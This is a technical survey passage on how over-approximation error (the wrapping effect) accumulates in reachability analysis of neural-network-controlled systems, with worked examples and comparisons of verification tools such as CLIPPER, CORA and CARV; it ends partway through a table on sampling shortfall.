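The effect was known several decades before neural-network verification. Ramon Moore, a founder of interval analysis, encountered it in the 1960s when he computed guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. Rudolf Lohner reduced it in the 1980s by letting the box rotate with the solution, and Arnold Neumaier studied ellipsoids as an alternative to boxes in a 1993 paper on the effect. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, cite Neumaier's paper and write that the problem is worse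 with a neural network in the loop. They divide the excess into a shape mismatch error, caused by storing the set in a shape that does not fit it, and a propagation error, caused by relaxations. Both errors are part of δ in the inequality above.

Maler (2014) points out in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* that a box with sides parallel to the axes remains one after shifting or scaling, but usually not after rotation. Rotation therefore gives the clearest example. Suppose each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees about the origin and shrinks it to 0.8 times its size. The starting set is the square [−1, 1]², whose half-width is 1.

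After one step, the true set is a smaller square standing on one corner. Its corners lie 1.13 from the centre, so the smallest upright box around it has half-width 1.13 and twice the square's area. The second step turns the true square upright again, with half-width 0.64. But the program applies that step to the box instead of the true square, and the smallest upright box around the result has half-width 1.28.

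The ratio of the computed box's area to the true set's area doubles at every step, so after ten steps it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. By then the true set is an upright square with half-width 0.107, while the box has half-width 3.44. The system contains no network and no disturbance, and the arithmetic is exact, so all of the excess comes from using boxes. The boxes grow even though every trajectory moves steadily towards the origin.

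The equations show what the boxes lose. One step of the map is

next x = 0.566x − 0.566y
next y = 0.566x + 0.566y.

The half-widths of the boxes follow the same equations with the minus sign removed, because a box allows x to be at its highest when y is at its lowest. Each new half-width is therefore 0.566 times the sum of the old ones, so the half-widths grow by a factor of 1.13 at each step. In the true system, the minus sign makes some contributions cancel in later steps, which the boxes do not account for.

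This gives a general test for linear systems. The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it sets the factor by which repeated multiplication grows or shrinks vectors in the long run. If A is the closed-loop matrix, its spectral radius determines whether the system settles, and the spectral radius of |A|, which is A with every minus sign removed, determines whether the boxes shrink or grow. Here the spectral radius is 0.8 for A and 1.13 for |A|. The spectral radius of |A| can never be smaller than that of A, and when 1 lies between them, the system settles while its boxes grow without limit.

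The size of the boxes depends on the rotation angle as well as on how much the map shrinks the plane. A rotation by 90 degrees turns an upright square into another upright square, so both spectral radii are 0.8 and the boxes are exact. With a rotation by 10 degrees, the box widths are multiplied by 0.93 at each step, so the boxes shrink more slowly than the system does. At 45 degrees, the boxes shrink only if the map multiplies lengths by less than 0.707 at each step.

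The cart from the previous section lies right on the boundary. With the control law u = −0.5p − v, its closed loop is

next p = 0.75p + 0.5v
next v = −0.5p.

The spectral radius of this matrix is 0.5, so in the long run the cart's deviations halve at each step. Without the minus sign, the spectral radius is exactly 1, so the boxes do not shrink to nothing. Starting from a box that extends 0.2 to either side of its centre in both position and velocity, they settle permanently at 0.24 in position and 0.12 in velocity. By step ten, the cart's reachable positions extend only 0.0005 to either side. These boxes can therefore never prove that the cart ends within 0.1 of its target, although it is within that distance almost from the start.

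Taking shorter time steps, the usual way to make a simulation more accurate, can make wrapping worse. If the rotating system moves smoothly and the program draws a new box twice as often, after each turn of 22.5 degrees, the half-width at the end of the same motion is 22.6 instead of 3.44. As the steps get shorter still, the half-width approaches 277. But shorter steps also reduce the excess from following curved paths, so a program that stores boxes has to trade one error against the other.

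More flexible shapes delay the problem but don't necessarily remove it. A zonotope is a symmetric shape made by adding line segments, called generators, around a centre. Two generators can describe a tilted square exactly. But each step of a nonlinear analysis adds generators to cover its approximation error, so the program must occasionally simplify the shape. Common methods do this by enclosing the surplus generators in a box, which reintroduces the wrapping effect.

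Krsmanović and colleagues measure the damage that boxing a generator g will do in the next step, where a matrix M acts on it. With |M| and |g| again meaning that minus signs are removed, and ‖·‖₁ meaning the sum of the sizes of the entries, their wrapping cost is

W(M, g) = ‖ |M| |g| ‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁.

For the rotating square after one step, one generator is (0.566, 0.566). The next step maps it to (0, 0.64), but maps the box around it to a set with half-widths of 0.64 in both directions. Replacing the generator with its box therefore increases the sum of the half-widths by 1.28 − 0.64 = 0.64. This measure compares |M| with M, as the spectral test does, but for one step and one generator, so it can be used when the matrix changes from step to step.

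### The double-integrator experiment

All these kinds of growth occur at once in a neural feedback loop. In 2021, Everett and colleagues compared six methods on the cart with its ten-neuron ReLU controller, over five one-second steps. There was no noise, so the excess came only from the calculation.

Two of the methods bound the network and the physics separately. CL-CROWN bounds the network's output with CROWN. CL-SG-IBP splits the input region into pieces, using simulations to guide the splitting, and applies interval bound propagation to each piece. Reach-LP is the joint method from the previous section. Reach-SDP, an older joint method, solves a semidefinite program instead, which takes longer but gives tighter bounds. Everett and colleagues also ran both joint methods with the starting set split into 16 parts.

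Each error below is a measured looseness, which is the area ratio minus one. The growth column assumes that the errors are from the fifth step and gives the factor by which the area ratio would have had to grow at every step to produce them.

| Method | Error | Growth of area ratio per step | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | 654,556 | 14.6 | 0.023 |
| CL-SG-IBP | 70,218 | 9.3 | 0.888 |
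| Reach-LP | 1,590 | 4.4 | 0.017 |
| Reach-SDP | 207 | 2.9 | 42.57 |
| Reach-LP, 16 parts | 34 | 2.0 | 0.263 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 parts | 12 | 1.7 | 670.26 |

Everett and colleagues do not state which step the errors refer to. They probably refer to the last step, because a separate graph plots the looseness at each step and the table compares the methods overall. In that graph, every method's bounds loosen over successive steps. The growth factors are averages, and part of the growth may come from a sample box that shrinks as the controller steadies the cart.

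The clearest comparison is between CL-CROWN and Reach-LP, which both use CROWN to bound the network and take about the same time. They differ in whether they keep the link between state and control. After five steps, their errors differ by a factor of about 400, which a factor of 3.3 per step is enough to produce. An advantage that looks modest after one step can therefore determine whether the fifth enclosure is useful. CL-CROWN's area ratio of 654,557 means that the sides of its enclosure are about 800 times too long on average, compared with about 40 times for Reach-LP.

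CL-SG-IBP's error is about nine times smaller than CL-CROWN's, so treating the network more carefully does help. But CL-SG-IBP's enclosure is still 44 times looser than Reach-LP's. This agrees with the scalar example, where even an exact range for the control could not restore the lost link between the control and the state.

The experiment covers one small network and one system with two state coordinates, and it predates the present form of tools that bound the whole step in one graph. The ranking of separate and joint methods follows from the mathematics and should carry over to other stabilising controllers, though the sizes of the errors may differ. Everett and colleagues applied an extension of Reach-LP to a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, for six steps of 0.3 seconds. The enclosures contained the samples but were looser than those for linear systems,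 because the oscillator's dynamics also needed a relaxation. They list the accumulation of error over many steps as an open problem.

### When the growth stops

By the inequality, if L plus the feedback fraction b is below 1, the excess can never exceed the fixed part of δ divided by 1 − L − b. With L = 0.7, b = 0.1 and a fixed part of 0.01, the limit is 0.05 for any horizon. The bounds can be looser in strongly contracting loops, where a step brings any two states much closer together, because a smaller L allows a larger b. With L = 0.99, b must be below 0.01 to meet the condition.

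Whether a loop counts as contracting depends on how one measures distance. For the cart with u = −0.5p − v, ordinary distance gives L = 1, so the inequality promises nothing. But suppose the distance between two states that differ by p in position and by v in velocity is the square root of

p² + 1.5pv + v².

Putting the next position and velocity into this formula gives exactly a quarter of the old value, so every step halves the distance and L = 0.5. States at equal distance from the centre form a slanted ellipse, and each step maps that ellipse onto a copy half its size. If the program encloses the starting box in such an ellipse and then tracks the ellipse instead of a box, the later steps add no excess. After ten steps the ellipse extends 0.00055 in position, compared with a true value of 0.00053, while the box extends 0.24.

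In *Lagrangian Reachability*, Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2017) apply this idea to differential equations. They multiply the radius of the enclosure by a stretching factor, which bounds how far apart two solutions can move during a time step. At each step they choose a weighted distance that makes the enclosure as tight as possible. Changing the distance helps because a nonlinear system may stretch states in different directions at different times. They expect the method to do well on systems that are stable in the long run.

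Limits on the control can also slow the growth. If a motor delivers at most one unit of force in either direction, the bounds on the control never need to exceed that, however loose the analysis of the network is. For the cart, the half-width in velocity then grows by at most 1 per step, and the half-width in position grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This growth is slower than exponential, but the boxes still soon become too large to be useful for most proofs. The excess stays bounded if the system would also settle without control and the boxes pass the spectral test.

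For linear systems with disturbances, a program can avoid the wrapping effect altogether. Maler describes the method, which goes back to Colas Le Guernic. Let each step multiply the state by A and add a disturbance from a set V, and let ⊕ mean that one takes every possible sum of a member of the first set and a member of the second. The set after k steps is

P(k) = AᵏP(0) ⊕ Aᵏ⁻¹V ⊕ … ⊕ AV ⊕ V.

The program stores the sum as a list of terms, because a single explicit shape would need more and more corners. The next set contains nearly the same terms, plus one for the starting set and one for the oldest disturbance, so each step needs little new work. The program can compute a polytope or a box from the list on request, but it never starts the next step from that simplified shape, so any excess in the shape does not carry over to later steps.

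If the rotating example has a disturbance of up to 0.1 in each coordinate at every step, keeping the terms separate gives a box of half-width 0.64 after ten steps, the tightest possible. Boxing at every step gives a half-width of 5.29. Over longer horizons, the half-width settles at 0.59 with separate terms but keeps growing with boxing at every step. According to Maler, a first prototype of the separate-terms method handled 1,000 steps of systems with 200 state variables in under two minutes.

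*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that guarantees the enclosure stays within a user-chosen Hausdorff distance of the exact reachable set. Some errors, such as the margin added to cover curved paths between two moments, affect only the current step. Others, mainly from disturbances and from simplifying the stored shape, carry over to later steps, and their limit rises linearly until the end of the horizon. If a step would exceed its error limit, the algorithm halves the time step and tries again.

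The errors that carry over obey

ε(k+1) = ε(k) + error added in step k,

which lacks the factor L of the earlier inequality. The contributions simply add up, because the program computes each from the original disturbance set and the exact motion of the system, and never pushes a simplified set through the dynamics again. If the system itself stretches distances, a new contribution can still be large, and the algorithm then needs finer time steps. Wetzlinger and colleagues prove that the method converges, so tighter accuracy costs more computation but remains attainable over any finite horizon.

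For smooth nonlinear differential equations, an algorithm by Zhang and Yap gives a similar guarantee. It covers the set of end states with many small boxes, whose union extends beyond the true set by at most a chosen amount in each coordinate. It requires that every starting state has a unique solution up to the end time. Greater accuracy requires more boxes, especially when the state has many coordinates, and the practical algorithm assumes smoothness that a ReLU controller lacks.

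Wrapping-free linear methods do not carry over directly to a neural feedback loop. They rely on applying a linear map to each term of a sum separately, which does not work for a ReLU. For example, ReLU(1 + (−1)) is 0, but ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1. As long as the whole reachable set stays between the kinks of the network, the loop is linear there and a program can use the list of terms. Once the set crosses a kink, different parts of it follow different linear laws. Maler describes the same obstacle for systems that switch between several linear laws. The list of terms no longer works at the switch, so the program has to enclose the set in a simpler shape before continuing.

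## What slows the growth, and at what cost

Remedies for loose enclosures address different causes. Calculating several steps at once reduces wrapping. Splitting a set into cells mainly tightens the relaxations, because the program fits its bounding lines over smaller regions. Shapes more flexible than a box fit the reachable set better. All of these take more time or memory, often so much that a program can use them for only part of the horizon.

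### Several steps at once

A step-by-step calculation, which much of the literature calls concrete, computes each enclosure from only the previous one. A multi-step or symbolic calculation writes the state as a function of the state several steps earlier and bounds that whole function directly. It computes no boxes for the steps in between, so those steps add no wrapping error.

In the rotation example, ten turns of 45 degrees have the same effect as a quarter turn, which leaves an upright square upright. A program that draws a box only at step ten therefore gets the exact half-width of 0.107, while one that draws a box at every step gets 3.44.

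The program also gets 0.107 if it draws a box at every second step instead of covering all ten steps in one calculation, because two steps make a quarter turn. If it draws one at every fifth step, it gets 0.215, because the set stands on a corner each time. Longer blocks of steps mean fewer boxes, but the result also depends on the set's orientation when the program draws each box.

The cart with u = −0.5p − v, whose one-step boxes settled at 0.24 in position, benefits as well. Two steps together give

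p after two steps = 0.3125p + 0.375v
v after two steps = −0.375p − 0.25v.

Starting from half-widths of 0.2, the box extends 0.138 in position after two steps and 0.090 after four, which proves that the cart ends within 0.1 of its target. After ten steps it extends 0.026, still about fifty times the true extent of 0.0005, but the box now keeps shrinking.

If a linear loop settles, the boxes shrink once the blocks are long enough, because the entries of Aᵏ and their absolute values approach zero as k grows. A loop that settles slowly while rotating may need long blocks, though.

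Multi-step calculation does not help where there is no wrapping to remove. The system that halves its state has only one coordinate, so an interval fits its reachable set perfectly. With λ = 0.5, the joint bounds multiplied the interval by 0.75 at each step. For two steps at once from [−r, r], the upper bound is

x(2) ≤ 0.5·x(1) + 0.25·(0.75r)
≤ 0.5·(0.5·x(0) + 0.25r) + 0.1875r
= 0.25·x(0) + 0.3125r.

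Its largest value is 0.5625r, which equals 0.75²r. All the excess here comes from the gap between the upper and lower lines, which the multi-step bound retains.

The term 0.75r in this calculation shows another limitation. Before the program can draw lines for the second pass through the network, it needs a range for x(1), which it gets from a step-by-step calculation. CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues' verifier, also runs through the horizon step by step before it computes any multi-step bounds. If the boxes from that first run are very large, the lines drawn over them fit poorly, and the multi-step bounds are looser as a result.

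### Alternating short and long calculations

How much computation a multi-step calculation needs depends on how the program represents the loop. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) replaces every nonlinear term in the physics with upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces. A ReLU network also consists of straight pieces, so the whole loop becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A solver then finds each coordinate's lowest and highest possible values at the chosen step.

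Each further step adds about as many constraints as the one before, and the 0/1 variables reintroduce the exponential worst case described in the first section. A controller with 300 neurons can add up to 1,500 0/1 variables over five steps.

OVERT therefore alternates between one-step and multi-step calculations. For example, it might compute nine one-step boxes, then compute the tenth enclosure with a ten-step calculation from the start. That enclosure becomes the starting set for the next block. The nine boxes supply the ranges over which OVERT bounds the nonlinear terms.

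In one test, an inverted pendulum's angle had to stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. One-step boxes alone were too loose to prove this. With multi-step calculations at steps 10, 20 and 25, OVERT proved it in 99 seconds. For a second pendulum controller with twice as many neurons, one-step boxes alone took just under four minutes, and alternating them with multi-step calculations took just under twelve.

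The gain was smaller on two other systems, a car and a cart that a swinging weight stabilises, where Sidrane and colleagues had to restart from a box every five steps to keep the programs solvable. The gain was also modest on an adaptive cruise control system, which they attributed to the loop itself. If a loop barely rotates or shears the reachable set, boxes lose little precision, and a multi-step calculation can recover little.

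NNV, an existing reachability tool adapted to discrete time for the comparison, ran for 483 seconds on the first pendulum and proved nothing. Over the first 20 steps, its sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's. They then reached widths of around a million and stopped containing the true states, probably because of numerical errors. On the cart with the swinging weight, NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes by step eight and did not finish within twelve hours, while OVERT took less than four minutes.

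A program can also skip the enclosure and use the solver to check directly whether any trajectory of the bounded system ends in an unsafe state. This avoids the excess from describing the final set as a box, and it is usually faster because the solver does not have to find the extremes of every coordinate. For the cart's 300-neuron controller, this cut the time from more than 18 hours to less than nine minutes. But each new unsafe region needs a new calculation, whereas a program can check one enclosure against any number of regions.

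*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) also builds mixed-integer programs, and leaves out the parts of the model that a given coordinate does not depend on. This saves less over long blocks, because each coordinate also depends on its own history back to the start of the block.

Even fewer control steps can be joined when the controller reads camera images. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), discussed by Akinwande and colleagues, studied an emergency braking system in which one network generates the camera image and another computes the braking force. They joined at most three control steps, or 0.15 seconds, into one network before the calculation became too large. Of 10,000 cells covering the possible distances and speeds, 3,868 remained undecided.

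Akinwande and colleagues prove some of these cells safe without analysing the network, using a check that takes microseconds. A cell passes if the gap to the obstacle is longer than the distance the car could travel without braking, slowed only by drag.

### Refining only where a proof fails

Alternating on a fixed schedule uses computation on enclosures that may never come near an unsafe region. In the first section's example, a loose box was harmless as long as it did not reach the wall. Rober and How (2024) base their CARV algorithm on this observation in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*.

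CARV computes boxes one step at a time until one overlaps an unsafe region. It then searches the preceding steps, up to a chosen limit, for a box it has already tightened, and recomputes the overlapping box from there with a multi-step calculation. If the overlap remains, it starts again from the starting set and works forward in multi-step blocks of the maximum length. It reports success only if no final box overlaps the unsafe region.

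Rober and How tested it on a double integrator and a ground robot. The double integrator was the same kind of cart as before, but with 0.2-second steps and a larger network. The robot had to drive around two round obstacles. For the robot, the fixed alternation in the table used one multi-step calculation every ten steps.

| Method | Cart, 30 steps | Ground robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One-step boxes, starting set split into cells | 20.8 s | 540 s |
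| Multi-step calculation throughout | 29.4 s | out of memory |
| Fixed alternation | 1.8 s, no proof | 9.7 s, no proof |
| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

For the robot, CARV used only one-step boxes up to step 35, where one overlapped the second obstacle. Splitting the starting set also gave a proof, but used about 40 times as much memory. The purely multi-step calculation produced 40 enclosures, as tight as those from splitting, in 390 seconds before it ran out of memory.

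The limit on block length mattered much less for CARV than for the fixed alternation. Neither method could prove the robot safe with a limit below eight steps, and both could at eight. At every longer setting that Rober and How tried, up to 24, only CARV succeeded. The fixed alternation probably failed because a longer interval between multi-step calculations leaves more one-step boxes in between, each looser than the last, and any of them can overlap an obstacle. Its schedules were uniform, so a hand-tuned one might have done better.

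Enlarging the obstacles shows how much margin each method leaves. The fixed alternation, at its one successful setting, failed when both obstacle radii grew by 0.002. Splitting still succeeded with an increase of 0.11. CARV succeeded with an increase of 0.20 when its blocks could be up to 10 steps long, and 0.29 when they could be up to 24. No method that describes its sets as boxes could have succeeded beyond 0.33.

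The drawback is that CARV's enclosures are tight only where a particular obstacle required it. If the obstacle moves, CARV may have to tighten different ones. Measured looseness is also not very informative about such a run, because CARV leaves many enclosures loose by design.

### Splitting into cells

A program can divide the starting set into cells instead of covering more steps at once. It computes enclosures for each cell separately and takes their union at each step. The result is sound because every starting state lies in some cell. The cells are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel.

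For a linear system, splitting reduces the size of the excess but not its growth rate. In the rotation example, cutting the square into 4 cells reduces the half-width after ten one-step boxes from 3.44 to about 1.77, and 16 cells reduce it to about 0.94. The box around each cell still grows by a factor of 1.13 at every step.

The program would need about 97,000 cells to come within a tenth of the true value of 0.107, and each further step would take about 28% more cells to keep the excess from growing. Drawing a box only at every second step gives the exact answer with one cell.

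Splitting can't restore the link between state and control that separate bounds lose. In the state-halving system, separate bounds make even the narrowest interval 50% wider at each step. With 1,000 cells, the half-width after ten steps is 0.059, slightly wider than with joint bounds at λ = 0.5 and no splitting.

With joint bounds, however, splitting the same system once removes all the excess. From [−1, 1], both neurons can be on or off. If the program cuts the interval at zero, each neuron keeps the same sign throughout each half, so the relaxation is exact. Each half also stays on its own side of zero in later steps, so the half-width after ten steps is the true 0.00098 for any λ.

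A single split can't handle all the kinks in a larger network, but smaller cells cross fewer kinks, so their relaxations are tighter. This is why splitting tends to help more with nonlinear networks than with linear maps, and why it reduced Reach-LP's error almost fiftyfold in the double-integrator experiment.

When the physics is nonlinear, splitting the starting set can determine whether the excess levels off. In the previous section's example of abrupt growth, the excess blew up after about fifty steps. Suppose the fixed 0.01 added at each step comes entirely from bounding a product over the starting set. Splitting the set into cells half as wide then reduces that amount to 0.0025, and the excess levels off at 0.029.

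The number of cells is the main obstacle. Cutting every coordinate into ten slices gives 100 cells for the cart, 10,000 for a system with four coordinates and a trillion for a drone with twelve. Even two slices per coordinate give 4,096 cells for the drone. Rober and How needed 6 × 6 × 18 cells for their robot, with the finest slices in the heading, which meant 33,696 enclosures over 52 steps. They found this pattern by trial and error.

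Adaptive methods split cells only where the tighter bounds justify the extra computation. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning* (2023) uses an estimate of how fast the enclosure's sides are shrinking or growing. A cell whose sides shrink by 10% per step will be about a third as wide after ten steps and can stay whole, while one whose sides grow by 13% per step will be more than three times as wide. When the method splits a cell, it either computes new bounds on the network for the smaller cells, which takes a lot of computation, or reuses the larger cell's bounds and refines only the rest of the calculation.

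CLIPPER can also split the set at a later step. This can separate states just before they reach a strongly curved part of the physics, which a cut in the starting set might not do. The lines CLIPPER draws for a cell hold only for trajectories that pass through that cell, so it has to restart its step-by-step calculation from each cell to get new ranges. The specification holds only if every cell passes the check.

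Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the starting set, allowing 96 cells in both cases. On two problems, the final enclosures were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume, but the calculation took 25% and 15% longer. The calculation for the second problem, attitude control of a rigid body, took 2,619 seconds. CLIPPER had certified the same problem in 3.5 seconds in its main test, so most of the extra time went into making the enclosures tighter than the proof needed.

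A program can also split on whether a neuron is on or off, and treat the two cases separately. The number of cases depends on how many neurons could be either on or off, not directly on the number of coordinates. CLIPPER can do this too, but on the twelve competition problems described below, its scoring rule always ranked splitting the system's states higher. On one problem with a 500-neuron controller, only seven neurons could be either on or off, and most of the looseness in the bounds came from the physics.

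### Shapes that fit better

A box has faces in fixed directions. Entesari and Fazlyab's adaptive polytopes also have flat faces, but the program chooses new directions for them at each step, using the directions in which the network's layers stretch the set most. In the rotation example, a square that turns with the set is exact at every step. Each face needs its own bound, so a polytope with many faces takes more computation than a box.

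A zonotope also handles the rotation exactly, because a linear map moves each of its line segments. The segments record how the current state depends on the starting state, which for a linear system is the same information that a multi-step calculation keeps. Boxing the zonotope every fifth step would give 0.215, as five-step blocks did.

A neural network makes the description grow because each neuron that could be on or off adds a segment to cover the gap between its upper and lower lines. A ten-neuron controller can add up to 500 segments over fifty steps, and the program must carry each one through every later step. Merging some of them into a box saves time but brings back the wrapping.

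Polynomial zonotopes replace the straight segments with polynomial terms, so they can describe curved sets. For example, the states (a, a²) for all a from −1 to 1 form an arc of a parabola. A polynomial zonotope can store this arc exactly, with an area of zero. The smallest box around the arc has an area of 2. The smallest convex set around it has an area of 4/3, so an ordinary zonotope, being convex, must have at least that area.

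The polynomial in a Taylor model can also follow curves. But multiplying two polynomials gives terms of higher degree, and the number of terms grows quickly. A full polynomial of degree three has 10 terms in two variables, 35 in four and 455 in twelve. Programs therefore limit the degree and move the higher-degree terms into the error interval. The interval doesn't record where in the starting set an error came from, so errors that would cancel in the real system add up.

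### Twelve competition problems

Akinwande and colleagues compared boxes with richer shapes on twelve problems from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify such systems. The team converted the problems from continuous time to fixed time steps, so the results apply to the discretised systems and may not carry over to the originals. The specification holds in eight of the twelve problems. In the other four, a tool counted as successful if it computed the enclosures.

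CLIPPER, which reports its sets as boxes, solved ten problems. CORA, a long-established tool that uses zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, solved eight, and immrax solved seven. CROWN-Reach and two tools based on mixed-integer programs solved four each. The mixed-integer tools could run on only four of the problems, mostly because they accept only ReLU controllers.

CORA had the smallest final volume on six problems and CLIPPER on two. The table shows the problems on which the two tools differed most and those that neither could solve.

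| Problem | State coordinates | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 106 s | 7 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 s | inconclusive |
| Airplane (specification fails) | 12 | 15 s | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

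In the unicycle and navigation problems, the reachable set rotates as the vehicle turns. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA does better there, since its zonotopes can rotate with the set, while boxes can't and so enclose extra space. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more, which takes time. For the standard navigation controller, CLIPPER's final set was even smaller than CORA's, but computing it took more than three times as long.

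The ranking reverses on the attitude-control and airplane problems. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to CORA's shapes, which need more computation as the number of coordinates and the size of the network increase. The better-fitting shape therefore ranks higher on small problems where the set turns, while the shape that needs less computation ranks higher on larger problems.

None of the six tools solved the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem. Docking has only four coordinates and linear physics, so its large starting set and large network probably matter more than its dimension. Its starting positions span 36 units in each direction, and its controller has 512 smooth neurons, all of which need a relaxation. Dimension alone doesn't explain the quadrotor result either, because the airplane also has twelve coordinates.

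CLIPPER's developers ran these tests themselves. They took the other tools' settings from the competition wherever they could, and corrected CORA's after finding that a default setting had inflated its volumes. Small differences in the counts also mean little, because there were only twelve problems.

CLIPPER bounds each product of speed and a sine or cosine as a whole. In a separate test on the unicycle, its developers broke these products into elementary operations and bounded each one. The enclosure at step 15 was 3.3 times smaller but took seven times as long to compute. The developers kept the faster bounds and relied on splitting to tighten them where a proof needs it.

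### Controllers that are easier to bound

Two networks can control a system identically and still differ in how tightly a program can bound them. The two-neuron controller in the state-halving system computes u = −0.5x, and so does

u = −0.5·ReLU(x + 5) + 2.5

for every x above −5. On [−1, 1], the input to this single neuron is always positive, so its relaxation is exact and the joint bounds halve the interval at every step. In the original controller both neurons switch at zero, and the result depended on λ. Training can favour networks of the first sort, with fewer neurons that switch inside the region that matters.

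Sidrane and colleagues retrained a controller with a penalty on the sizes of its weights, which pushes many of them to zero and leaves the solver with simpler constraints. This made computing the reachable sets significantly faster. The test was preliminary and covered only one type of network, and they did not study how the penalty affected the quality of the control.

A second comparison comes from two navigation problems in CLIPPER's tests, which have the same robot, starting set, obstacle and goal but different controllers. One controller had standard training, and the other had adversarial training, which makes a network's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. CLIPPER finished eight times faster with the adversarially trained controller, and CORA finished 36 times faster. This is only one pair of networks, but the effect is large and appears in two tools that work very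 differently.

Other approaches take the bounds into account during training. Shen and Chou made DiffReach differentiable, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects the size of the enclosures and adjust the weights to shrink them. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) adds a layer that gives the network the same input for all states in a small cell. The network then has a single output for each cell, which can be computed by running the network once, without relaxation. However, the controller cannot respond to differences within a cell.

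Training cannot remove every cause of growth. Whatever the controller does, the cart's position changes each second by the average of its old and new velocities:

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.5v(t) + 0.5v(t+1).

Under any linear control law u = −kp − mv, the old position enters the new position with coefficient 1 − 0.5k and the new velocity with coefficient −k. Box widths depend only on the absolute values of these coefficients, and |1 − 0.5k| + 0.5|k| is never less than 1. For the old velocity, the corresponding sum, |1 − 0.5m| + 0.5|1 − m|, is never less than 0.5.

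Therefore, the position half-width plus half the velocity half-width can never decrease from one box to the next. In the cart example, this sum starts at 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. It is still 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3 when the half-widths settle at 0.24 in position and 0.12 in velocity. No choice of k and m can make the one-step boxes shrink to nothing, but two-step blocks did so with the original control law.

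## What sampled trajectories show about looseness

Most tools don't report how far their enclosures extend beyond the reachable set. Wetzlinger and colleagues note that other tools for linear systems leave this distance unknown, while their own algorithm bounds it. Engineers therefore compare enclosures with simulated trajectories, but a gap between the two can come from the simulations as well as from the enclosure.

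### Excess and shortfall

Every simulated state is reachable, because the simulation starts from an allowed state and follows the system's own equations under allowed disturbances. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, build their method on this fact. A sound enclosure contains every reachable state. In any coordinate, the true upper limit therefore lies between the highest simulated value and the upper limit of the enclosure. This splits the gap between them into two parts:

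enclosure limit − highest sample = (enclosure limit − true limit) + (true limit − highest sample).

The first bracket is the enclosure's excess over the true limit, and the second is the samples' shortfall from that limit. In the cart example with the loose box, the enclosure ended at position 2.20, the true limit was 1.40 and the highest simulated position was 1.38. The gap of 0.82 between the enclosure and the samples consisted of 0.80 of excess and 0.02 of shortfall.

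In practice, an engineer knows only the total gap. If the enclosure is sound, neither part can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. A small gap therefore proves that a sound enclosure is tight in that coordinate. A large gap could come from either part, so it doesn't prove that the enclosure is loose.

How the gap changes over the horizon gives a further clue. Wrapping does not affect samples, because a simulation follows individual points instead of fitting a shape around a set. In the rotation example, every simulated point stays within the true half-width of 0.107 after ten turns, while the boxes grow to 3.44. The simulation also runs the network on the actual state, so it never pairs a state with a control computed for a different one. Set-based tools can lose this link between state and control at every control update, and according to *Verification of Neural-Network Control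 Systems* (2021), the accumulated error quickly makes their results useless.

Samples also correctly handle unknown constants, such as a drone's payload during a flight. Lew and Pavone give the example of a system that starts at 1 and multiplies its state by θ at each step, where θ is either 1 or 2 but never changes. After two steps the state is 1 or 4. A step-by-step set calculation gives 1, 2 or 4, because it allows θ to switch between steps. Each simulation keeps one value of θ throughout, so it can only end at 1 or 4.

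A gap between the enclosure and the sampled states that widens with the horizon suggests that the enclosure is accumulating excess. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) saw this in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* when they ran the ten-neuron controller from Everett and colleagues' experiments for nine steps. The Reach-LP enclosures became looser over time, even with the starting set split into 16 parts, while the sets estimated from 1,000 samples did not.

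The test used a million samples as the true set, so it could not detect states that those samples missed. This limitation is minor because there are only two starting coordinates and no noise. If a later coordinate is the sum of two starting coordinates, a million random samples typically come within about 0.1% of its maximum, and 1,000 samples come within about 4%. A 4% shortfall on both axes adds only about 0.08 to the measured looseness, while the smallest error in the double-integrator comparison was 12.

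The inference fails if the samples also cover a smaller share of the reachable set's volume over time. This happened when Lew and Pavone trained a network to imitate a double integrator with four state coordinates and simulated it for ten steps from 100 different starting sets. The cause isn't obvious, because the share would stay constant in an exactly linear system without disturbances, where each step multiplies the covered and total volumes by the same factor. The reason coverage can fall is much clearer in systems with disturbances.

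### Twelve random inputs

Let the state be a single number that starts at 0 and changes at each step by a disturbance between −1 and 1. After twelve steps it is the sum of twelve disturbances, so it can be anything from −12 to 12. Interval arithmetic gives exactly this range.

Suppose an engineer simulates the system 10,000 times, drawing each disturbance uniformly from [−1, 1]. The highest final state will typically be about 7.2, or 60% of the true maximum of 12. With a million runs, it will typically be only 73% of the maximum. Getting close to 12 requires nearly all twelve disturbances to be near 1 in the same run, but random draws mostly cancel. The chance that a run ends above 10.8, which is 90% of the maximum, is about one in 220 billion.

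The table shows that the highest sampled state falls further short of the exact maximum as the horizon grows. The second column gives the median of the highest state in 10,000 runs, and the last gives the measured looseness of the exact interval.

| Steps | Highest sample | Share of true maximum | Measured looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 4.79 | 80% | 0.25 |
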